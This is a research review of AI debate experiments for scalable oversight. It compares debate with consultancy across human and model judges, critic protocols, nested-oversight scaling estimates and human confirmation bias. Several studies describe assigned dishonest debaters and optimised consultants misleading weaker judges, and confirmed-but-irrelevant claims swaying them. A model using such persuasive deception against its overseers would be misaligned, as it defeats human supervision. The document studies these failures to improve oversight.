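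One possible reason was that neither side had answered the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals by professional writers. The experimenters kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges who had the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences could easily be due to chance. When judges were given a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments.

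### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read any of the story except what the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round.

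Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The comparison matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But the evidence for a difference is modest. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, and that calculation treats the judgements as independent, although many concerned the same story. The consultancies also started months after the debates, with a partly different group of people, and the researchers could only partly control for these differences.

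The judges' mistakes help to explain the gap. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debates), but a dishonest one could leave out the passage that mattered. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had missed important evidence, as in 46% of the wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie.

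The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It was also bad at finding evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

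### Model debaters that people could learn from

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported clear gains from model debaters. The best debaters ran on GPT-4-Turbo, argued for three rounds and could mark quotations for the software to check. Debates and consultancies were both limited to 900 words, so neither protocol had the advantage of giving the judge more to read.

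They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows the results alongside those of Michael and colleagues.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | about 50% (implied) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
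| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | about 50% (implied) | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The advantage over consultancy is more reliable because the same judges answered the same questions under both protocols. Human judges also had a fair idea of when to trust their verdicts. In debates where they couldn't question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges ask questions during the debate didn't raise their accuracy.

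### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants didn't

Khan and colleagues used two methods to make their debaters more persuasive without training them or using the answer key. In *best-of-N*, which worked better, a debater writes N versions of its next argument, usually up to 16. Another model, which can't see the story, reads each version beside a stock reply that just claims the opponent is wrong, and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate. In *critique-and-refinement*, a critic that can see the story suggests improvements, another model selects the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrites its argument.

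They then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this selection and rewriting, and gave them chess-style ratings. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, leaving more room to improve at defending false ones.

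Part of the decline in consultancy follows from arithmetic. Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so if they win 80% of their cases overall, the judge can be right at most 70% of the time. To reach that maximum, they must win every case in which they defend the right answer and 60% of the others. A debate between two copies of one model has no such limit, because one copy wins whenever the other loses. Extra persuasiveness then changes the judge's accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

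Stronger debating helped the honest side more on these stories. The stronger debaters quoted more genuine passages, and a true answer presumably has more of those to support it. This may not hold in every subject. Kenton and colleagues used three reading tasks and newer models, and also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to make their debaters more persuasive without clearly improving the verdicts.

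### What changed after the first experiments

Genuine quotations can't explain why the later experiments succeeded, because Parrish and colleagues' excerpts also came straight from the stories. Extra time probably doesn't explain it either, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results in their pilot, and allowing five minutes in the second experiment didn't make the arguments useful.

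More rounds of rebuttal don't seem to matter much for model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges of trained debaters were as accurate after one turn as after two. People may benefit more, because many of Michael and colleagues' judges went wrong by stopping after the first round.

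Debater skill is a more plausible explanation. When Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But Parrish and colleagues' writers weren't obviously unskilled. Two readers gave a sample of their arguments an average rating above 7 out of 10.

The most important difference between the two experiments was probably the judges' access to the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had the story and excerpts, were already right about three-quarters of the time, so the arguments had to improve on that. Michael and colleagues' judges started with almost no information, and in 91% of cases they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Any genuine quotation added to what they knew, and Michael and colleagues didn't test whether the quotations would have helped as much without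 the arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately and together, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. A dishonest debater can use arguments to explain evidence away or make up a plot. In their first experiment, Parrish and colleagues had found much the same pattern with human judges, who were slightly more accurate with excerpts alone than with excerpts and arguments. The positive and null results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because in both, the quotations helped judges more than the arguments did.

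People might still need some argument to see why a quotation matters. In the pilot for their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues had some judges answer from the excerpts alone before they could see the story, but they used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### When a few checks made judges worse

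If genuine evidence is what helps the judge, checking a few claims should help too. In 2026 a researcher tested this in an informal experiment and posted the results online. A model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It couldn't see the description, but it could use another copy of the 70B model to check whether the text supported a particular claim, and the reply was yes, no or not addressed.

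| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five checks than with none, though they made fewer with five than with two. The last row covers only 39 debates, while each of the other rows covers 318. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3%, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 39 debates, so the perfect score is weak evidence that many checks solve the problem.

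The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these involved a misleading reply. In one, the judge asked whether the text said an organisation had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the reply was "no", which made an honest claim look false. For the smaller judge, about 80% involved a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. Once the check confirmed the claim, the judge trusted that debater's whole case.

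The first problem is largely a fault in the checking model. The second would remain even if that model were perfect, and it seems likely to affect people as well, since a confirmed fact can make the claims around it seem more credible. Surprisingly, the larger judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about, even without any checks or verified quotations. The dishonest debaters may have been very weak, or the right answers may have looked more plausible than the wrong ones. The experiment did not test the judge without a debate, so it does not show how much the debates themselves contributed.

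### Does debate do more than find the right passage?

One objection to all the positive results is that debate only retrieves evidence and doesn't make a difficult question easier to judge. Results from judges who could read the text largely support this objection. Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time with the story and no debate, compared with 76% after a debate without the story. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, every judge did best when it simply had the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained a lot from the article but nothing from a debate without it.

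Judges who can read the evidence should therefore read it. Debate is more useful when there is too much to read, and the results with human judges are encouraging. Michael and colleagues' judges came within about nine percentage points of the estimated accuracy ceiling after seeing 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 89% for readers who had unlimited time and the full text, though those readers answered a broader set of hard QuALITY questions.

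The objection also leaves out the opponent's contribution. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, but their judges made more mistakes. Debate helped because the opponent could quote the passage a dishonest debater had avoided. A search tool could also find that passage, but only if the judge knew what to search for.

Two opposing debaters can retrieve evidence for the judge only if the text contains a relevant passage. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Such cases are closer to debates in which the judge can see all the evidence and has to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' results for those debates were mixed.

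## Debate experiments in which the judge is less capable than the debaters

When nothing is hidden from the judge, debaters can help only with the reasoning.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate with weaker judges in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In six of the tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Five of these used only text and covered college subjects, graduate science, common misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic. The sixth used questions with images.

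When the experimenters assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. But consultancy with assigned sides is a weak baseline, and debate did less well against direct answering. On the five text tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037), but this is weak evidence because four judges were tested. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1), and neither did Gemini 1.5 Pro on the image questions, which only it could judge.

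Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results from the two judges of intermediate ability, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They suspect that training had prepared all the judges to answer questions rather than to judge arguments. Telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't help and often hurt, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

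They also compared open consultancy with open debate, where only one debater chooses its side, using only the existing conversations in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions. In open consultancy, the judge believed the model about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, these effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, so its overall accuracy was about the same in both formats, but weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

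### A critic that is free to agree

Kenton and colleagues suggested trying a debate in which both debaters choose their positions freely and may end up agreeing. Elasky and colleagues tested a similar design, proposer-critic debate, in 2026. The critic first says whether it agrees with the proposer's solution and why. Both models then give two speeches, written simultaneously, and neither can change sides. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the coding debates, the models are told that both win if the solution is right and the critic agrees, and that both lose if it is wrong and the critic misses the error.

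They compared this full debate with three shorter formats. In *answer-only*, the judge reads just the solution. In *open consultancy*, the proposer also defends it. In *critique-only*, the judge reads only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Solutions to the programming problems had to pass hidden tests. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved alone.

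| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
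| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairs.

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong answers. The reported counts imply that Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of 47 wrong solutions after consultancy and 22 after debate. It wrongly rejected three of the 72 right solutions after consultancy and one after debate. The extra text alone doesn't explain the gain, because when a second consultant wrote and defended its own solution to each programming problem, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse.

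In one programming problem, a critique helped the Qwen judge find a bug that it missed without one. The task is to build a tree, a branching structure of linked nodes, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. For a tree with n nodes, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added an easy case of its own and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, which neither debater had worked through, and saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5.

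### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the answer-only judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The next table gives macro-F1 scores relevant to the critic's ability. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their agreements and disagreements.

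| Debater and judge | Critic's own verdict | Judge, answer only | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Debate brought the judge to about the critic's level when the critic was much better than the judge at identifying wrong solutions, but changed almost nothing when the critic was no better. A large model can be a better debater than its judge and still be unable to help the judge identify wrong solutions.

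Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three successful pairs, judges did this for 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop. Having a critic apparently made these two judges check less.

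In one debate, the critic warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

The evidence for the two conditions is at most suggestive. The experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show whether checking matters once the critic is better than the judge. Nobody compared the reviewer's labels with a person's.

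A later account by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also makes the judge's checking look less impressive. The judge in the larger Qwen pair has a recall of 0.875 when the critic is right and 0.466 when it is wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping", although it was told to verify the solution for itself. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which must explain part of the drop. But a judge can write out a check after it has already sided with the critic, and a reviewer who sees only the transcript could easily mistake this for verification.

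### How much depends on the judge's starting point

Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model used for the debaters, raised the answer-only score from 0.66 to 0.80. The score after debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Simplifying the judge's instructions also narrowed debate's lead over consultancy. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and other warnings, the 35B judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy but barely changed after debate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate led by 1.9 points, which could have been due to chance. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format.

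Part of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate when it had no critic. Debate still had the benefit of making the verdicts less sensitive to the choice of judge and prompt. But the stronger judge is the same model as the critic, so people who trusted that model could ask it directly and get nearly the same accuracy.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

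For the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions after the full debate as it did after the critique alone. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds.

A rebuttal is most useful when the critic has made a false objection that the judge might believe, but critics made few of these. They objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of all cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code. Most of their mistakes were missed flaws, which the proposer had no reason to point out.

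When a critic did raise a false objection, rebuttal didn't always remove it. In one puzzle, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row, but the critic repeated the mistake. In a programming debate, a critic skipped a counter update when tracing the code, then gave the same faulty trace again after the proposer pointed out the error. The rule against changing sides probably contributed, since a critic that saw its mistake had no way to withdraw.

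More text also gave the judge more chances to make mistakes. In some debates, the Qwen judge accepted a correct program after the critique but rejected it after the rebuttals, even though both debaters agreed that it was correct. In one full debate, the judge wrongly claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above the supposed bug made this impossible.

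Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend using only an answer, one critique and a verdict, which cost about 13 cents a puzzle for the Gemini pair, compared with 49 cents for a full debate. Their experiment doesn't test whether rebuttals are useful during training.

### Mathematics, where consultancy did harm

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings of models and subjects. The table gives macro-F1 for the three mathematics pairings, with the Gemini puzzles for comparison.

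| Pairing | Answer only | Consultancy | Critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (mathematics) | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (mathematics) | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (mathematics) | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss pair counts as one of the five successes because the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution alone, so consultancy lowered its score and debate did not improve it. For the weakest pair, the judge scored five points lower after a full debate than after reading the solution alone. Compared with that baseline, debate gives large gains on the same three pairings as before and a gain of about five points for the larger Qwen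 pair on mathematics.

Consultancy probably does harm because a fluent defence makes a judge more willing to agree. When Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the less capable models, they found much more false agreement after consultancy than in the other formats. This makes consultancy a poor baseline even when nobody forces the consultant to lie. If a study reports only that debate beat consultancy, debate may not have helped the judge at all.

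The mathematics scores also need some caution, because marking only the final answer can count flawed reasoning as correct. A month earlier, Elasky and colleagues had left out mathematics problems marked this way. In one of their trial debates, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without checking it.

Faulty answer keys can distort results even more on code. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% for the answer-only judge. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, and found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks when they reviewed it. One task asks for a value for each day in a range that includes both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote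 programs that gave ten, which the judge accepted and the test marked wrong.

### A dispute about the measure

In a comment on Elasky and colleagues' post, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with skilled human debaters, questioned the use of macro-F1. He expected consultancy to make judges accept more answers. Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided, so debate might score better than consultancy even if the judge had learned nothing about which answers were right.

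*Youden's J* avoids this problem. It is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0, however many answers it accepts. The first two rows of the table are based on an assumed proposer accuracy of 60.8%, and the other two on the published counts for Claude Opus 4.5 on the puzzles.

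| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 60.8% | 0.378 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 0.494 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after consultancy | 69.7% | 0.615 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 after debate | 80.7% | 0.773 | 0.52 |

Neither of the first two judges can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the one that accepts everything scores higher on accuracy and the one that tosses a coin scores higher on macro-F1. Michael was right about the bias but overstated it. He gave a score of 0.18 for a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random when half the answers are right, but that judge's macro-F1 is about 0.40.

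Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy would make consultancy look better than it is. Their example was an Opus judge that always agrees with the consultant, and so scores 60.8% in accuracy but only 0.378 in macro-F1. The arithmetic is correct, but the example doesn't match their data, in which Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 14 of the 47 wrong solutions after consultancy.

Their other replies are stronger. For the larger Qwen pair on code, they calculated the macro-F1 of judges that accept answers at random, but at the same rate as the real judges. Such random judges would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so the bias accounts for about one point of a 14-point gap. They also report that debate's advantage in Youden's J is statistically significant on all five pairings where they claim a benefit.

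The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on the measure used. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy, probably because wrong answers were a minority and most of the improvement was on those. On the two sets of puzzles, the gain in accuracy was about 11 points.

### Whether a critic that may agree is still a debater

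Michael also objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra machinery. In his view, research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters that are really opposed, and letting the critic choose its side avoids that test.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial. They chose this design to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since neither protocol then forces a model to defend something it thinks is false. They hope to train models on both adversarial and cooperative debate. For cooperative debate, they propose a scheme in which one side gains and the other loses when the debaters disagree, neither gains when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

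For checking an ordinary model's answers today, a critic that is allowed to agree seems the better choice, because it rarely raised false objections on the puzzles. However, it can miss a flaw and confidently endorse a wrong answer. The Opus critic endorsed 24 of the 47 wrong solutions. A critic told to oppose every solution might have found some of those flaws, but it would also have had to argue against the 72 correct solutions.

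Michael's objection holds, though, when the experiments are treated as a test of the theory. The theorems rely on an opponent that wins by exposing a false claim. In these experiments the judge does about as well as the critic and often accepts its mistakes, so the verdict is only about as reliable as the critic. The critic and judge in each pair also came from the same model family, and another commenter pointed out that such models may overlook the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues thought this likely and planned to test mixed pairs.

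Forcing the debaters to disagree wouldn't be enough to reproduce the theory either, because both kinds of experiment let them argue however they like. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study such free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a judge's accuracy changes as the debaters' lead in capability grows. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had many models judge three-round debates with assigned sides, and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. If a judge's rating exceeds the debater's by d points, the expected chance of a correct verdict is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings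 give 50%, and a 200-point lead for the judge gives 76%.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters didn't change the judge's accuracy. One would expect this if a stronger model argues both sides better and the improvements cancel out. Results were similar for logic problems and long stories. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ability made little difference in either role.

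Engels and colleagues used these trends to model *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps, and that this figure approaches 50% as the gap grows.

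A judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, so a success rate of 51.7% means that the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. The same calculation gives 9% to 14% for three other games, such as spotting a hidden fault that another model has planted in a program. Comparing these rates with debate's is misleading because guessing almost never wins the other games, though Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four. The estimate is also extrapolated from straight lines fitted to fairly simple games, and nobody ran the chain of supervision.

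The gap in solve rates between debater and judge may be a poor predictor of how much debate helps. On code, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 points more than its judge. Debate beat consultancy by at least seven points for the Qwen pair but made no measurable difference for the gpt-oss pair. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one grid puzzle in eight and trailed its debater by 50 points, yet it gained as much as any judge except Claude Opus 4.5. It couldn't find the rule behind most of the grids, but it could check a proposed rule against the examples once a critic had told it where to look.

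## Experiments on the prior beliefs and biases of human judges

In the first sandwiching experiment, in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable model about multiple-choice questions, some from MMLU and some about the long texts in QuALITY. On both sets, they answered more questions correctly than either the model alone or people working without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts.

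Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect a less encouraging explanation, that people often just answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Their reanalysis of the conversations found that on MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a replication the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

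A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any argument. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30 of them, including 10 that the model gets wrong. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, they get 85 right. Their advantage over the model comes entirely from the 10 questions it gets wrong, so the advantage disappears once a better model gets those right too.

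The message counts can't prove this explanation, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, so the gain there may have a different cause.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

To remove the advantage of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues chose questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They gave 192 people four questions, each with two possible answers, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. The model was GPT-3.5, according to the description of the method. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. Everyone then questioned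 the model freely.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but the totals imply that they also missed about 100 that it had got right. In 40 of the 72 successes, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so those successes don't show good judgement.

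Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both sides made no significant difference to people's overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. On the questions the model had got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with model judges in open debate, but their judges also rejected more right answers. Recchia and colleagues saw no such increase. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

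In a second experiment, people could check the answers online. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question. Participants gave a probability for each answer at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and after their research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

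After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident in a whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it, much as the small model judge did in the experiment with fictional worlds.

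That is plausible, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which a short search would mislead anyone. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right just as often on average (73%), but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved everyone else's scores towards its own 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

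Recchia and colleagues tested only simple protocols. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), they say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They also argue that researchers should check whether a protocol does better than deferring to the model. This standard is hard to meet when the model is usually right, and most debate experiments avoid it by telling the consultant which side to argue.

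### Debates about subjects on which people have beliefs

Judges may also have their own beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people and models judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptical ones. Models with human-like personas were more accurate judges than both models without personas and people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in Rahman's study, and that people's accuracy improved, though by less than in the 2026 study.

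People probably already had strong opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people's beliefs are weaker, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy so that an earlier one couldn't influence their judgement.

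Participants first chose between two opposing general statements, such as that people have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research but decided such flights weren't viable. Each false specific statement fitted the false general one, so a person who was wrong about the general point would tend to be wrong about the specific one too. Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned answer. Most then answered the specific question again.

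The table shows accuracy before and after. Two of the groups later discussed the question with others, but the figures are from before that discussion. The sizes of those two groups and the combined row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
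| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

In Carro and colleagues' main result, the debate-only group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy. The debate-only group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which was possible because the false statements were designed to fit a mistaken belief that about half the group held. Of the 45 people with that belief, 9 chose the right specific statement before the debate and 20 did afterward.

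The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because more of its members held the correct general belief. The two groups' final scores are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, and 57.6% isn't significantly better than guessing. The changes of mind are better evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, compared with 16 and 18 after consultancy.

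But the low starting point probably exaggerates the benefit. Across all three groups that read debates, accuracy rose by about 10 points instead of 16. With 324 people, this smaller gain is much less likely to be due to chance, and the final 58.6% is clearly better than guessing.

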